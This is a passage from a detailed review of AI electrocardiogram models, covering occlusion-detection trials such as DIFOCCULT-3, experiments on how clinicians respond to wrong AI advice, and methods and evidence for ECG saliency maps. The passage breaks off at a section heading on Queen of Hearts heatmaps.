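The risk of an occlusion after a negative result also depends on why the doctor was worried. In the Houston study of patients for whom doctors had already called the team, 19% of those with a negative result had an occlusion, though not all of their ECGs met the STEMI criteria. The 1.5% from Sweden comes from a study that included anyone with chest pain, so a doctor whose patient is in severe pain should not rely on it. It would be safer to contact the interventional cardiologist and use a repeat ECG or bedside ultrasound to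 help decide whether to stand the team down. Those steps should not delay angiography when the patient's condition already justifies it.

DIFOCCULT-3 has criteria for classifying these ECGs that don't rely on the app. If ST elevation meets the thresholds but may have another cause, such as a thickened ventricle, the researchers count the ECG as STEMI, but they count it as OMI only if it shows a further sign of occlusion. For a thickened ventricle, that sign is ST elevation at least 15% as large as the QRS complex. A reader can measure this ratio on the tracing, but the app's "Not-OMI" result doesn't come with a measurement to check.

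### DIFOCCULT-3 has reported only secondary results

DIFOCCULT-3 is the larger test of treating suspected occlusions as emergencies whether or not they meet the STEMI criteria. The trial ran at 18 Turkish centres, and the approach a centre followed each day depended on which cardiology team was on duty. On OMI days, doctors searched for occlusions and could use the app. On STEMI days, the app gave no result and showed a message to continue usual practice.

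*A Diagnostic Paradigm Shift in Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Aslanger, Aggül and colleagues, 2025) gives the main outcome as death or readmission to hospital for any reason within one year. Syfrah lists the same outcome as a second primary endpoint for patients who had signs of an occlusion but did not meet the STEMI criteria. The researchers chose a target of 6,000 patients to detect a 13% relative reduction in deaths and readmissions.

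Powerful Medical's *PMcardio Reports Positive RCT Results and Late-Breaking Clinical Science for STEMI Detection* (2025) announced results from a conference in San Francisco that October. For patients with an occlusion but no typical ST elevation, the time from ECG to treatment was nearly five hours shorter in the OMI group. More patients in that group also had normal flow in the artery after treatment, and their heart wall motion recovered better. All of these were secondary outcomes. In another release that day, Powerful Medical (2025) called them "promising secondary endpoint data" and said it expected survival results in 2026.

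The trial had met several secondary endpoints, but its primary result was not yet available in mid-2026. Milzi and colleagues described the trial as still under way in a paper published that August. The positive announcement does not show that patients in the OMI group lived longer or stayed out of hospital.

The five-hour gain also comes partly from the trial's design. On OMI days, the protocol sent patients with a suspected occlusion straight to the laboratory, while on STEMI days it allowed patients with the same ECG to wait if they had no high-risk signs. The shorter time shows that hospitals can carry out the faster approach, which matters given the delays that Milzi and colleagues found. Better flow and wall motion are closer to a benefit for patients, but the announcement doesn't report how large those differences were.

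A later analysis covered 4,089 of the trial's 6,007 patients, all without diagnostic ST elevation. Aslanger and Aggul (2026) report in *The new occlusive/non-occlusive MI paradigm* that doctors using the OMI approach identified 63.7% of the occlusions (811 of 1,274). In the STEMI group, the guidelines' high-risk criteria identified only 7.1%. The 7.1% looks too low to describe the criteria themselves, since 24.1% of the patients with occlusions in Milzi and colleagues' study met even the stricter American version. Turkish doctors may often have failed to apply or record the criteria. The abstract also contains errors, including a count of 98 out of 1,287, which is 7.6% rather than 7.1%.

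Even on OMI days, doctors missed more than a third of these occlusions. They also classed about one in five patients without an occlusion as needing emergency treatment.

The trial cannot isolate the app's contribution. Doctors on OMI days also used bedside ultrasound and their own judgement, and the cardiologists had training in subtle signs of occlusion. The researchers considered it unethical to ask cardiologists with that training to withhold emergency treatment on STEMI days, so the two groups had different cardiologists. If the OMI group does better after a year, the result will support the whole approach, but the app may account for only part of the improvement.

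The enrolment rules could also favour the OMI group. According to the registry entry, a patient with an ECG diagnosis of OMI stays in the trial even if later blood tests rule out a heart attack. On STEMI days, the same patient would enter only after a positive troponin test, unless the doctor suspected an occlusion for another reason. False alarms could therefore add patients at low risk of dying to the OMI group alone. The later analysis includes 2,195 patients from the OMI group and 1,894 from the STEMI group. This difference fits the explanation but may have other causes.

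A second randomised trial of AI detection of occlusions is expected to finish collecting its main data in August 2027. Syfrah describes how the researchers will compare each patient in one group with each patient in the other. They will look first at cardiovascular death within 30 days and then, if the two patients tie, at whether an occluded artery was treated within 120 minutes. Most patients survive the first month, so treatment time will probably decide many of the comparisons, and the trial could count as a success without showing fewer deaths.

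### Time savings reported from Belgium

In its announcement with corpuls, Powerful Medical also states that a large Belgian health system that introduced Queen of Hearts treated confirmed heart attacks 48 minutes sooner and patients with STEMI equivalents about six hours sooner. The announcement cites no study for these figures. It does not name the health system, give the number of patients treated or specify whether 48 minutes is a difference in averages or medians.

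The wording suggests a comparison of treatment times before and after the hospitals introduced the model. Such a comparison cannot show that the model caused the improvement. A health system that installs new software may also retrain staff, change ambulance routes or add a second on-call team, and any of these could speed up treatment. Staff may also work faster because they know someone is timing them.

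Treatment could also appear faster because researchers identified patients differently before and after the model was introduced. For the earlier period, they might find patients with STEMI equivalents by searching past angiograms. For the later period, they might count only the patients the model flagged, which would leave out those whose occlusions it missed and who probably waited longest for treatment. A control group of similar hospitals without the model would help account for changes that affected every hospital, but researchers would still need to identify patients the same way in both periods.

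### How often doctors overrule the model

None of these trials or implementation reports states how often doctors overruled an occlusion model, or shows who was right when they did. Most accuracy studies could not have recorded this. In the American study of 1,032 emergency activations, researchers ran Queen of Hearts on the ECGs afterwards (American College of Cardiology, *AI-Based ECG Analysis Significantly Improves STEMI Detection, Reduces False Activations*, 2025). The Californian researchers likewise compared actual care with a hypothetical pathway. These studies show where the model and the doctors differed, but not how the doctors would have responded to its output.

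DIFOCCULT-3 could provide the missing numbers. On OMI days, doctors saw the app's result before deciding, and the trial's forms record why each patient went to the catheterization laboratory. Researchers could count how often doctors followed or rejected "OMI" and "Not-OMI" results, then compare each decision with the angiogram. They would have to allow for arteries that reopen before a delayed angiogram, which would make a wrong rejection of an "OMI" result look right.

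## What happens when the AI's advice is wrong

Data from routine care and from trials such as DIFOCCULT-3 can show what doctors did when a model happened to be wrong, but in an experiment researchers can choose when the advice is wrong and compare clinicians who see it with clinicians who do not. A limited search found no experiment that gave clinicians deliberately wrong outputs from a neural network ECG model. The closest evidence comes from studies of chest X-rays, written cases, simulated consultations and heart scans. In most of these studies, clinicians had other evidence to weigh against the advice.

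### An ECG experiment in which the advice was always right

Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me or Show Me?*, asked 23 physicians at a German university hospital to diagnose nine ECGs. For three of the ECGs, the researchers supplied the correct diagnosis in writing and presented it as the output of a very good but imperfect algorithm. Average accuracy was 56% without help and 80% with the written diagnosis.

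The physicians therefore failed to use some of the correct advice, although part of the missing 20% may come from half marks for incomplete answers. Grundgeiger and colleagues suggest that some physicians did not believe the diagnosis because they could not find the relevant signs on the tracing. Looking for those signs is a sensible way to check a rhythm disorder, but a clinician who checked low ejection fraction alerts the same way would reject most of the correct ones.

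### Biased predictions in respiratory failure

In a 2023 JAMA study, Sarah Jabbour and her team tested how clinicians respond to wrong AI advice. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly cannot keep the blood's oxygen or carbon dioxide at safe levels. They judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways.

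AI models rated the same three diagnoses. One model was reasonably accurate, and the researchers had deliberately biased the others. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of the clinicians also saw heatmaps that explained the ratings by marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table gives their accuracy with each kind of model, as reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

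| Model | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Clinicians' accuracy was about 11 percentage points lower with the biased models than when they worked alone, and about three points higher with the standard model. If a biased model had made one in five of the predictions and the standard model the rest, their average accuracy would have been about the same as when they worked alone.

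Clinicians should have been able to spot the bias from the heatmaps, which highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. But the heatmaps recovered only about two percentage points of accuracy, which could be due to chance. Many may not have known what to look for, since two-thirds were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patients' characteristics.

These clinicians could see the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and X-ray, and their accuracy still fell. An ECG model can have a similar bias if its score partly reflects the patient's age, but a clinician would have less evidence to help them notice it.

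### Errors planted in a chatbot's advice

Clinicians might resist wrong advice better if they had training and could choose whether to consult the AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

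Blinded reviewers scored each physician's reasoning, including the proposed next diagnostic steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the planted errors, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors did not affect scores in the three cases with sound advice, they lowered scores in the other cases by an average of about 28 points. About 70% of participants in each group chose to consult the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

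Every physician in the trial had access to a chatbot's advice. The 14-point difference therefore combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice, as in the Brno comparison of correct and incorrect printouts. A third group without the chatbot would have separated the two effects.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy on 72 physicians trained to use AI. They used ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice again contained errors in three of six cases. Half saw a reminder of the chatbot's accuracy on benchmark tests, plus a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation, with the rating averaged from three other language models. Physicians who received this nudge scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

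The trial tested the reminder and the rating together, so either could have produced the gain. A hospital could easily add a similar reminder to an ECG alert by printing the share of its past alerts that proved correct. A traffic light would be harder to provide, because other ECG models would judge the same tracing and might make the same mistake. Physicians in the trial could also reread the case when they saw a red light, whereas a clinician warned to doubt a low ejection fraction alert would have little to reread.

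### How often clinicians make the same mistake unprompted

A clinician who gives the same wrong answer as the AI may have reached it by chance or through the same reasoning, without following the AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose cases were chosen to be difficult to diagnose. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and generated suggestions, but the doctors saw them in only 140.

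When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 56.9% of consultations with the suggestion displayed and 40.4% with it hidden. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). After adjustment, it was 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8), so the data are consistent with anything from no overreliance to a great deal of it. With the suggestion displayed, 29 first diagnoses matched wrong advice, and we would expect about 21 of them to have matched even if it had been hidden.

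The published counts also allow a comparison with correct suggestions.

| Assistant's main suggestion | Doctor agreed, suggestion hidden | Doctor agreed, suggestion displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

Showing doctors the suggestion raised their agreement with it by about 18 points when it was right and 17 when it was wrong. They seem to have given it about the same weight either way, though the numbers are too small to be sure. They could question the patient and ask for examination findings, but even that did not clearly help them tell good advice from bad.

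Overall, the doctors, who could give up to three diagnoses, included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. In the easiest quarter of cases, however, they did slightly worse with it. That result comes from an exploratory analysis. The researchers' affiliations include Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

### Experience helps when the reader can see the finding

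In two imaging studies, experienced readers resisted wrong advice better than inexperienced ones. In one, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

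*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar pattern for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. Nine readers examined brain scans, some of which had false AI findings. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 such scans unremarkable without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times.

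An expert can look at the artery the AI has marked and recognise a harmless variation. Experience in reading ECGs probably protects much less against a false alert for low ejection fraction, though knowing the patient may still help.

### Cardiologists who rejected correct advice

Specialists can also err in the opposite direction. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026) asked five cardiologists at an Arkansas hospital to report 200 echocardiograms with and without AI. The AI flagged all 100 patients with severe narrowing of the aortic valve and 18 of the 50 with moderate narrowing.

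No cardiologist consistently accepted the AI's advice. As a group, they detected 79.4% of severe cases without it and 83.8% with it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.073). The AI had flagged every severe case, so each time the cardiologists missed one with its help, they had rejected a correct alert. This happened in about 81 of 500 assisted readings.

Most of the rejections involved patients with a low gradient, meaning a pressure difference across the valve below the usual threshold for severe disease. The cardiologists rejected about 28% of correct alerts in these patients, compared with 3% when the gradient was high. They evidently trusted the AI less when it conflicted with a familiar measurement. Doctors face the same kind of conflict when they receive an occlusion alert for a patient who does not meet the STEMI criteria.

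The AI changed referrals more clearly than diagnoses. With its help, the cardiologists were better at choosing which patients to send for further investigation (AUC 0.823, against 0.787 without it, p = 0.016). A study that recorded only diagnoses would not have shown this improvement. Some cardiologists may have doubted the alert but thought it worth another test, which is often the right response to advice a clinician cannot confirm.

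Playford and colleagues provide little evidence about the effect of wrong advice, because their published results do not show how often the cardiologists accepted the AI's 18 false alerts. The AI's manufacturer, Echo IQ, sponsored the study and employs or pays three of the five authors.

### Wrong predictions and wrong treatment

The Michigan team's follow-up, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), comes closest to measuring what clinicians do next. It asked 259 clinicians which treatments they would give in more cases of respiratory failure (antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure or steroids for COPD). On the conditions where the AI tended to be wrong, 62% of treatment decisions were correct without AI and 50% with its predictions (p < 0.001).

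For some clinicians, the researchers replaced the model's wrong predictions with a message that it was deferring to the clinician. Treatment accuracy partly recovered, but these clinicians left more conditions untreated than when they worked without AI. This increase was largest among those who had never used AI in their practice. All of them had ticked a box confirming that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition, but some may still have taken it as a sign that nothing was wrong.

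The same could happen when an ECG model cannot process a recording. A clinician who reads "no result" as "normal" may skip a scan that the symptoms justify.

### From a wrong reading to a wrong next action

In the studies of respiratory failure, brain scans and mammograms, clinicians could often reach the right answer from the material provided, so if their accuracy fell when the AI was wrong, they had given its advice too much weight. The same reasoning applies to a false report of atrial fibrillation, and partly to an occlusion alert.

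Having a physician check the tracing does not work for a false low ejection fraction alert. In the earlier example, an alert from the hypothetical model raises a patient's risk from 11% to about 50%. Suppose a physician then thinks the tracing looks normal. If that physician is as accurate as those Golany and colleagues tested (about 70% for both sensitivity and specificity), this reading multiplies the odds by 0.43 and lowers the risk to 30%. The true risk is probably higher, since the physician and the model rely on some of the same signs.

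Whether the chance of a weak heart is 30% or 50%, the physician should order an echocardiogram. That decision is good even if the alert later proves false, so belief in a false alert should not be counted as an error. The physician would make an error by starting heart failure treatment before the scan, or by postponing an urgent operation because of the alert alone. When the model misses a weak heart, the physician would make an error by cancelling a scan that the patient's breathlessness had already justified.

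The Stockholm physicians interviewed by Allgårdh and colleagues thought that false positives could lead to unnecessary investigations, monitoring or admission, and that false negatives could delay treatment. Allgårdh and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluations of these models measure referrals and additional investigations as well as accuracy.

Clinicians could in principle learn when an ECG model is wrong from the results of the scans they order. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this kind of learning with another hidden trait, sensitivity to a medicine. An AI wrongly classified fictitious patients as more or less sensitive, and physicians could discover the error only by treating patients and seeing the outcomes. They struggled to learn from this evidence, and clinicians using an ECG model would usually have even less of it.

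### An experiment with low ejection fraction alerts

Researchers could test these errors using written cases based on real patients who had an ECG and an echocardiogram at about the same time. Each case would include the tracing, the symptoms and any earlier heart scan. Researchers would also tell clinicians how accurate the model is, then randomly assign each clinician to see the case with an alert, with a negative result or with no model at all. The clinician would then choose the next step, such as an urgent echocardiogram, a routine one, immediate treatment or no action.

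An expert panel would decide beforehand which steps the available information justified, without knowing the patient's ejection fraction. The table gives three examples.

| Patient | Model's wrong output | Justified next step | Wrong next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathless, never scanned, low ejection fraction | No alert | Echocardiogram | Leaving out the scan |
| Breathless, never scanned, normal ejection fraction | Alert | Echocardiogram | Treating heart failure without a scan |
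| No symptoms, normal scan last month, normal ejection fraction | Alert | No new scan for now | Treating heart failure or repeating the scan at once |

The group without the model would show how often clinicians choose the wrong step anyway, as the hidden suggestions did in Madrid. Suppose 20% of clinicians omit a justified scan without the model and 35% do so after a false negative result. Overreliance would then account for the difference of 15 percentage points. Researchers would need roughly 140 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. They could measure underreliance by counting how often clinicians omit a justified scan after a correct alert.

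The chatbot trials planted errors in half of the cases, which is probably more than physicians would tolerate in practice. For ECG alerts, an error rate of one half would be realistic or even low, since six out of seven alerts were false in the earlier screening example. False negatives are much rarer, at about one in 200 in that example. The experiment would have to include more of them than a clinic would see, but each clinician could receive only one or two.

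Researchers could show some participants the echocardiogram result each time they order a scan. By varying whether the first two alerts are correct, researchers could test whether early false alarms make clinicians ignore later alerts. Because a scan ordered on paper uses no real resources, participants might order one for every patient. Giving each participant a limited number of scans would force them to choose which alerts to follow up.

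## Do saliency maps and other explanations help clinicians judge the output?

A clinician who cannot confirm an alert from the tracing might still judge it better if they knew which part of the ECG led to it. Developers try to show this with a saliency map, which colours the parts of the ECG said to have influenced the model's output most. A useful map has to reflect what the model computed, fit what cardiologists know about the heart and lead clinicians to better decisions. A map may meet one of these requirements but not another, for example if it looks sensible to a cardiologist but misrepresents the model.

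### Five methods applied to one ECG

Suppose a model gives an ECG a score of 0.80 for a blocked coronary artery, and the tracing shows a tall, broad T wave in lead V3. The clinician wants to know whether that T wave produced the score.

The simplest method measures how much the score would change if one voltage changed slightly. Mathematicians call this rate of change a gradient:

saliency(l, t) = |∂p / ∂x(l, t)|

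Here p is the score and x(l, t) is the voltage in lead l at time t. If raising the peak of the T wave by 0.01 millivolts lifts the score from 0.800 to 0.804, the gradient there is 0.4 per millivolt. The program repeats the calculation for every voltage and gives the largest values the strongest colours. But a gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a voltage, not how much that voltage contributed. If the score is already 0.99, a taller T wave may barely change it, and the map could show the T wave as pale even though the T wave produced the score.

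Integrated gradients reduce this problem. The program starts from a baseline, such as a flat line, and turns it into the patient's ECG in small steps. It calculates the gradients at each step and averages them:

contribution(l, t) = [x(l, t) − b(l, t)] × average gradient at (l, t)

Here b is the baseline. The contributions add up to the patient's ECG score minus the baseline's score, so if the ECG scores 0.80 and the flat line scores 0.05, they total 0.75. The T wave in V3 might account for 0.40 of that. The contributions depend on the choice of baseline. With a flat line at zero, any point where the patient's voltage is also zero gets a contribution of zero, so the method cannot colour a flat stretch where a P wave is missing, even though a missing P wave is one of the two signs of atrial fibrillation.

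Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) uses the network's last layer of filters instead of the voltages. As *Automated multilabel diagnosis on electrocardiographic images and signals* describes, the program calculates how strongly the score depends on each filter's output and averages this over the whole ECG to get one weight per filter. It then multiplies each filter's output by its weight, adds the results and lays the sum over the ECG as a heatmap.

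Grad-CAM maps can be very coarse, because the last layers of a network divide the recording into few positions. For *CoAt-Mixer*, a model that detects a thickened left ventricle, the map was a single row of 125 values, which the researchers stretched to fit the ECG image. On a ten-second recording, each value would cover 0.08 seconds, about as long as a QRS complex. A single row also cannot distinguish leads, so a coloured T wave in V3 would have the same colour in every other lead.

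A program can also hide part of the ECG and run the model again. If flattening the T wave in V3 lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.45, the T wave gets a value of 0.35. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) alters many combinations of segments and fits a simple formula that estimates how much each segment contributes to the score. *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* applied both LIME and Grad-CAM to several foundation models. A weakness of hiding segments is that the score may fall partly because the altered heartbeat resembles nothing in the training data.

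Some researchers have instead built models whose inputs can be drawn as heartbeats. In *Improving explainability of deep neural network-based electrocardiogram interpretation* (2022), van de Leur, Bos and colleagues describe a network trained to compress an averaged heartbeat into a short list of numbers, called factors, and to redraw the heartbeat from them. After training on more than a million ECGs, the network used 21 factors. To see what each factor does, the researchers varied it while holding the others at their average, and drew the resulting heartbeats. One factor closely follows the heart rate, and another is related to the PR interval. A separate statistical model predicts the condition from the factors. For the patient in the example, a clinician might see a high value for a factor that makes T waves taller, which shows the shape of the abnormality as well as its location.

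### Maps that may not reflect the model

A program that coloured the tallest waves on every ECG would produce neat, plausible saliency maps without using the model. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, checked 12 explanation methods for this kind of failure. They trained networks on more than 870,000 ECGs to recognise nine ordinary findings, such as atrial fibrillation, and the average AUC was above 0.95 for each finding.

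The saliency methods often produced different maps for the same ECG and network. Maps from closely related methods could be nearly identical, with a correlation of up to 0.96, but correlations between methods built on different principles were uniformly low. A clinician who saw only one map could not tell that another standard method would have coloured different waves.

Arends and colleagues also trained each network ten times from different random starting weights. The average correlation between maps made by the same method for the different versions ranged from 0.29 to 0.82. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between the networks, because two networks can learn to use different signs of the same condition. It would still be a problem in practice, since a software update could move the colours on a map even when the ECG and the diagnosis stayed the same.

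In another test, they replaced the weights of an atrial fibrillation network with random numbers, one layer at a time, until nothing it had learned remained. A map that depends on the network should then lose all resemblance to the original. Most did, but maps from input gradients and two related methods kept some resemblance. One of those two methods, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the ECG and had given the most consistent maps across the ten versions. Its consistency may therefore come partly from the shape of the ECG, which would make it poor evidence that the maps are faithful.

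Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, reached a more favourable view of input gradients with a different test. They trained networks to predict the height of a particular wave, so they knew which part of the heartbeat a good map should highlight. A network that predicts the height of the P wave in V1, for example, should depend mainly on that wave. The other three methods, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, often gave the most colour to the QRS complex, even when the task concerned the P wave or T wave. Wagner and colleagues report that only input gradients gave the most colour to the correct part of the heartbeat in all six experiments, although they write in a caption that all the methods favoured the QRS complex. They also note that a network might use the QRS complex to locate the other waves, so some of that colour could be correct.

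The two studies do not fully contradict each other, because a map could point to the right wave in a trained network and still keep some of the ECG's outline after the weights have been randomised. Randomisation is also an imperfect test. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) lists several factors that affect the test's results, including noise in the gradients, the order in which researchers randomise the layers and how they process the maps beforehand. That input gradients did not reach zero correlation is therefore a reason for caution, but not enough to reject the method.

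Researchers can also delete the highlighted points and see how quickly the model's accuracy falls. Arends and colleagues replaced the most strongly coloured 1% of points with values interpolated from their neighbours plus a little noise, then repeated this until they had altered 30% of the ECG. The methods differed in how well they identified points that mattered to the network. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (2022) combined a similar deletion test with two scores for how well the colours fall on the expected part of the ECG. Those two scores can mislead because, if a network uses a shortcut, a faithful map should colour the shortcut and would score badly.

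### Agreement with known signs

Wagner and colleagues also checked whether networks rely on the signs that cardiologists use. For each condition, they took the 100 ECGs with the highest scores, lined up the heartbeats and averaged the saliency maps, which were computed from input gradients. A map of a single ECG would be weaker evidence, because a researcher can easily pick an example that looks convincing.

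The averaged maps mostly agreed with the textbooks. For an old heart attack in the lower wall, they highlighted the Q wave, the first downward part of the QRS complex, in leads II, III, aVF and aVL. Cardiologists look for deeper and longer Q waves in II, III and aVF. For a thickened left ventricle, the maps most strongly highlighted the tall peaks in V5, V1 and V6. A common rule for this diagnosis uses the height of the peak in V5.

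A saliency map shows where in the ECG the network is sensitive, but not what it responds to there. In left bundle branch block, a conduction disorder that widens the QRS complex, Wagner and colleagues could not tell from the map whether the network used the width. They therefore ran a concept-based test, collecting ECGs that met a rule, such as the one for a widened QRS complex, and finding the direction in the network's internal values that separated them from other ECGs. If shifting the values in that direction consistently raises the score for the condition, the network uses the concept or something close to it. By this test, the networks used the experts' rules for all the conditions examined.

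This agreement is reassuring but unsurprising, since the networks learned from labels that experts had assigned using much the same rules. For a hidden condition, there is no established rule to compare with. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography to predict regurgitant valvular heart diseases*, on models that predict leaking heart valves, averaged the 10,000 ECGs with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, then plotted both averages. Comparing the plots shows what high-scoring ECGs tend to look like. Some of the differences may reflect age or another illness common among high-scoring patients, so the plots do not prove that the network used every visible difference.

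### A highlighted T wave in two conditions

A saliency map can help by directing a clinician's attention to something they can judge, even if it does not perfectly reflect the model's calculation. For example, a map might highlight the T waves in V2 to V4 after an occlusion alert. Clinicians can check whether these are hyperacute, which is a recognised sign of a blocked artery. They can compare the T waves with the preceding QRS complexes and with an older ECG, then repeat the recording a few minutes later. If the T waves are new and growing, the alert becomes much more believable.

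A saliency map might also colour the same T waves after a low ejection fraction alert. Katsushika's team and van de Leur's team both linked inverted T waves, among other signs, to a low ejection fraction. But many people whose hearts pump normally also have them, and no shape or size of T wave confirms a weak ventricle, so a reader who looks closely at the coloured waves will usually be as uncertain as before. Seeing that the waves are abnormal should not add confidence in the alert either, because the model has already used them to calculate its score.

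A saliency map is even less useful when the model gives no alert. If the network missed a weak ventricle, it did not respond strongly to any sign of one, so the map will not highlight anything informative.

### The cost of models that can be explained

Models based on factors avoid some of these problems, because a drawing can show that the T wave is inverted, not just that it is important. Van de Leur and colleagues reported almost no loss of accuracy. For detecting an ejection fraction below 35%, the AUC was 0.90 with the factors and 0.91 with an ordinary network. They confirmed their results in a separate population-based dataset.

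In a letter, *The explainability of the latent variables is limited to the synthesis*, Yamaguchi (2022) objected that the factors explain how the program draws an ECG, not why a patient has a weak ventricle. Yamaguchi added that several of the important factors correspond to familiar measurements, such as QRS width, so researchers could train a model on those measurements directly. Van de Leur's team defended its method in a reply, *Variational auto-encoders improve explainability over currently employed heatmap methods* (2022). Yamaguchi's objection is strong for clinicians who want a reason for the diagnosis, but it matters less to someone auditing the model, who mainly needs to know which features of the ECG raise the score.

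Later work suggests that the loss of accuracy can be substantial. *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models* (Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues, 2025) used the same ECGs to compare models that predict age, sex and death within five years. The table shows some of these models, from least to most explainable.

| Model | Age (average error, years) | Sex (AUC) | Death within five years (AUC) |
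|---|---|---|---|
| Network using the ten-second ECG | 7.50 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Network using one averaged heartbeat | 7.60 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Small network using 80 factors | 8.38 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Linear formula using 80 factors | 10.04 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Model that also draws the typical ECG for each outcome | 10.76 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

The program loses some accuracy when it compresses the heartbeat into factors, because the factors leave out rare and subtle details. It loses more when researchers replace the small network with a linear formula, which lets a reader see what each factor adds.

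Two design choices help explain why van de Leur and colleagues found such a small loss. Their ordinary network also received only an averaged heartbeat, so both models lacked information about the rhythm. They predicted low ejection fraction from the factors with a large set of decision trees rather than a linear formula, and then needed another explanation method to rank the factors. Patlatzoglou and colleagues did not test low ejection fraction, so the loss from using a fully explainable model for that condition is unknown.

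### What happens when doctors see the explanations

In the German experiment by Grundgeiger and colleagues, a correct written diagnosis raised physicians' accuracy from 56% to 80%. The physicians also read three ECGs that had the relevant segments marked in colour but no diagnosis, and their accuracy on these was 66%. With so few participants, the difference from unmarked ECGs could easily be due to chance (p = 0.68).

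Eye tracking showed that physicians spent 50% of their viewing time on the relevant segments when these were marked and 31% when they were not. But time spent on those segments did not correlate with accuracy. Naming the diagnosis seemed to help more, perhaps because a doctor can look at the right segment without knowing what it means.

Many participants found the marks distracting and hard to ignore, and some felt biased towards the marked segments. They also reported less autonomy than with a plain ECG. Fourteen of the 23 preferred the written diagnosis, and four or five preferred the marks (the paper gives both numbers). Those who liked the marks valued reaching their own conclusion quickly.

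These results probably overstate how much saliency maps help. The marks were always correct, and the researchers appear to have chosen them, whereas a network's map can be wrong even when its diagnosis is right. However, the experiment did not test a diagnosis and marks together, which is how commercial products present them. Grundgeiger and colleagues suggest that the combination might raise accuracy further. They also propose showing support only on request, so that doctors can first read the ECG in their usual way.

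In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict a patient's sex from an ECG, which doctors cannot normally do. The network was right in 74% of test cases. Two physicians then examined Grad-CAM heat maps of the ECGs that the network had classified with the most certainty, and neither could find a feature that the maps consistently highlighted. The physicians expected the colour to fall on the same part of every heartbeat, but it usually fell on different parts of successive QRS complexes.

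The physicians had less confidence in the network after seeing the maps. Although lower confidence would be appropriate for a model that makes many mistakes, Storås and colleagues blame the explanation method rather than the network. If they are right, a poor map can lead clinicians to rely too little on a model that works reasonably well. The study included only two physicians, neither of them a cardiologist, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

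Clinicians nevertheless tend to like saliency maps. In the needs assessment for *Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia detection from electrocardiograms* (2025), medical professionals preferred them to counterfactual pictures, which show how an ECG would have to change for the model to give a different output, and found that the maps corresponded more clearly to the way they read ECGs. Arends and colleagues, who focused on whether maps reflect the model, suggest that counterfactuals might support clinicians better, so the explanations clinicians prefer may not be the most trustworthy.

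Colour highlighting may also make clinicians trust an output more without helping them judge it. Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues showed 23 interviewees ECGs on which warm colours indicated a prolonged QT interval. One clinician said that seeing part of the tracing highlighted "automatically adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws". Another worried that readers would neglect the areas that weren't highlighted. These colours represented an interval that clinicians could measure themselves. A neural network's saliency map looks similar but gives them no measurement to check, so they would have less reason to give the conclusion extra weight. In Jabbour's experiment on respiratory failure, heatmaps that exposed a model's bias barely reduced the harm from its wrong predictions.

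### The heatmaps sold with Queen of Hearts

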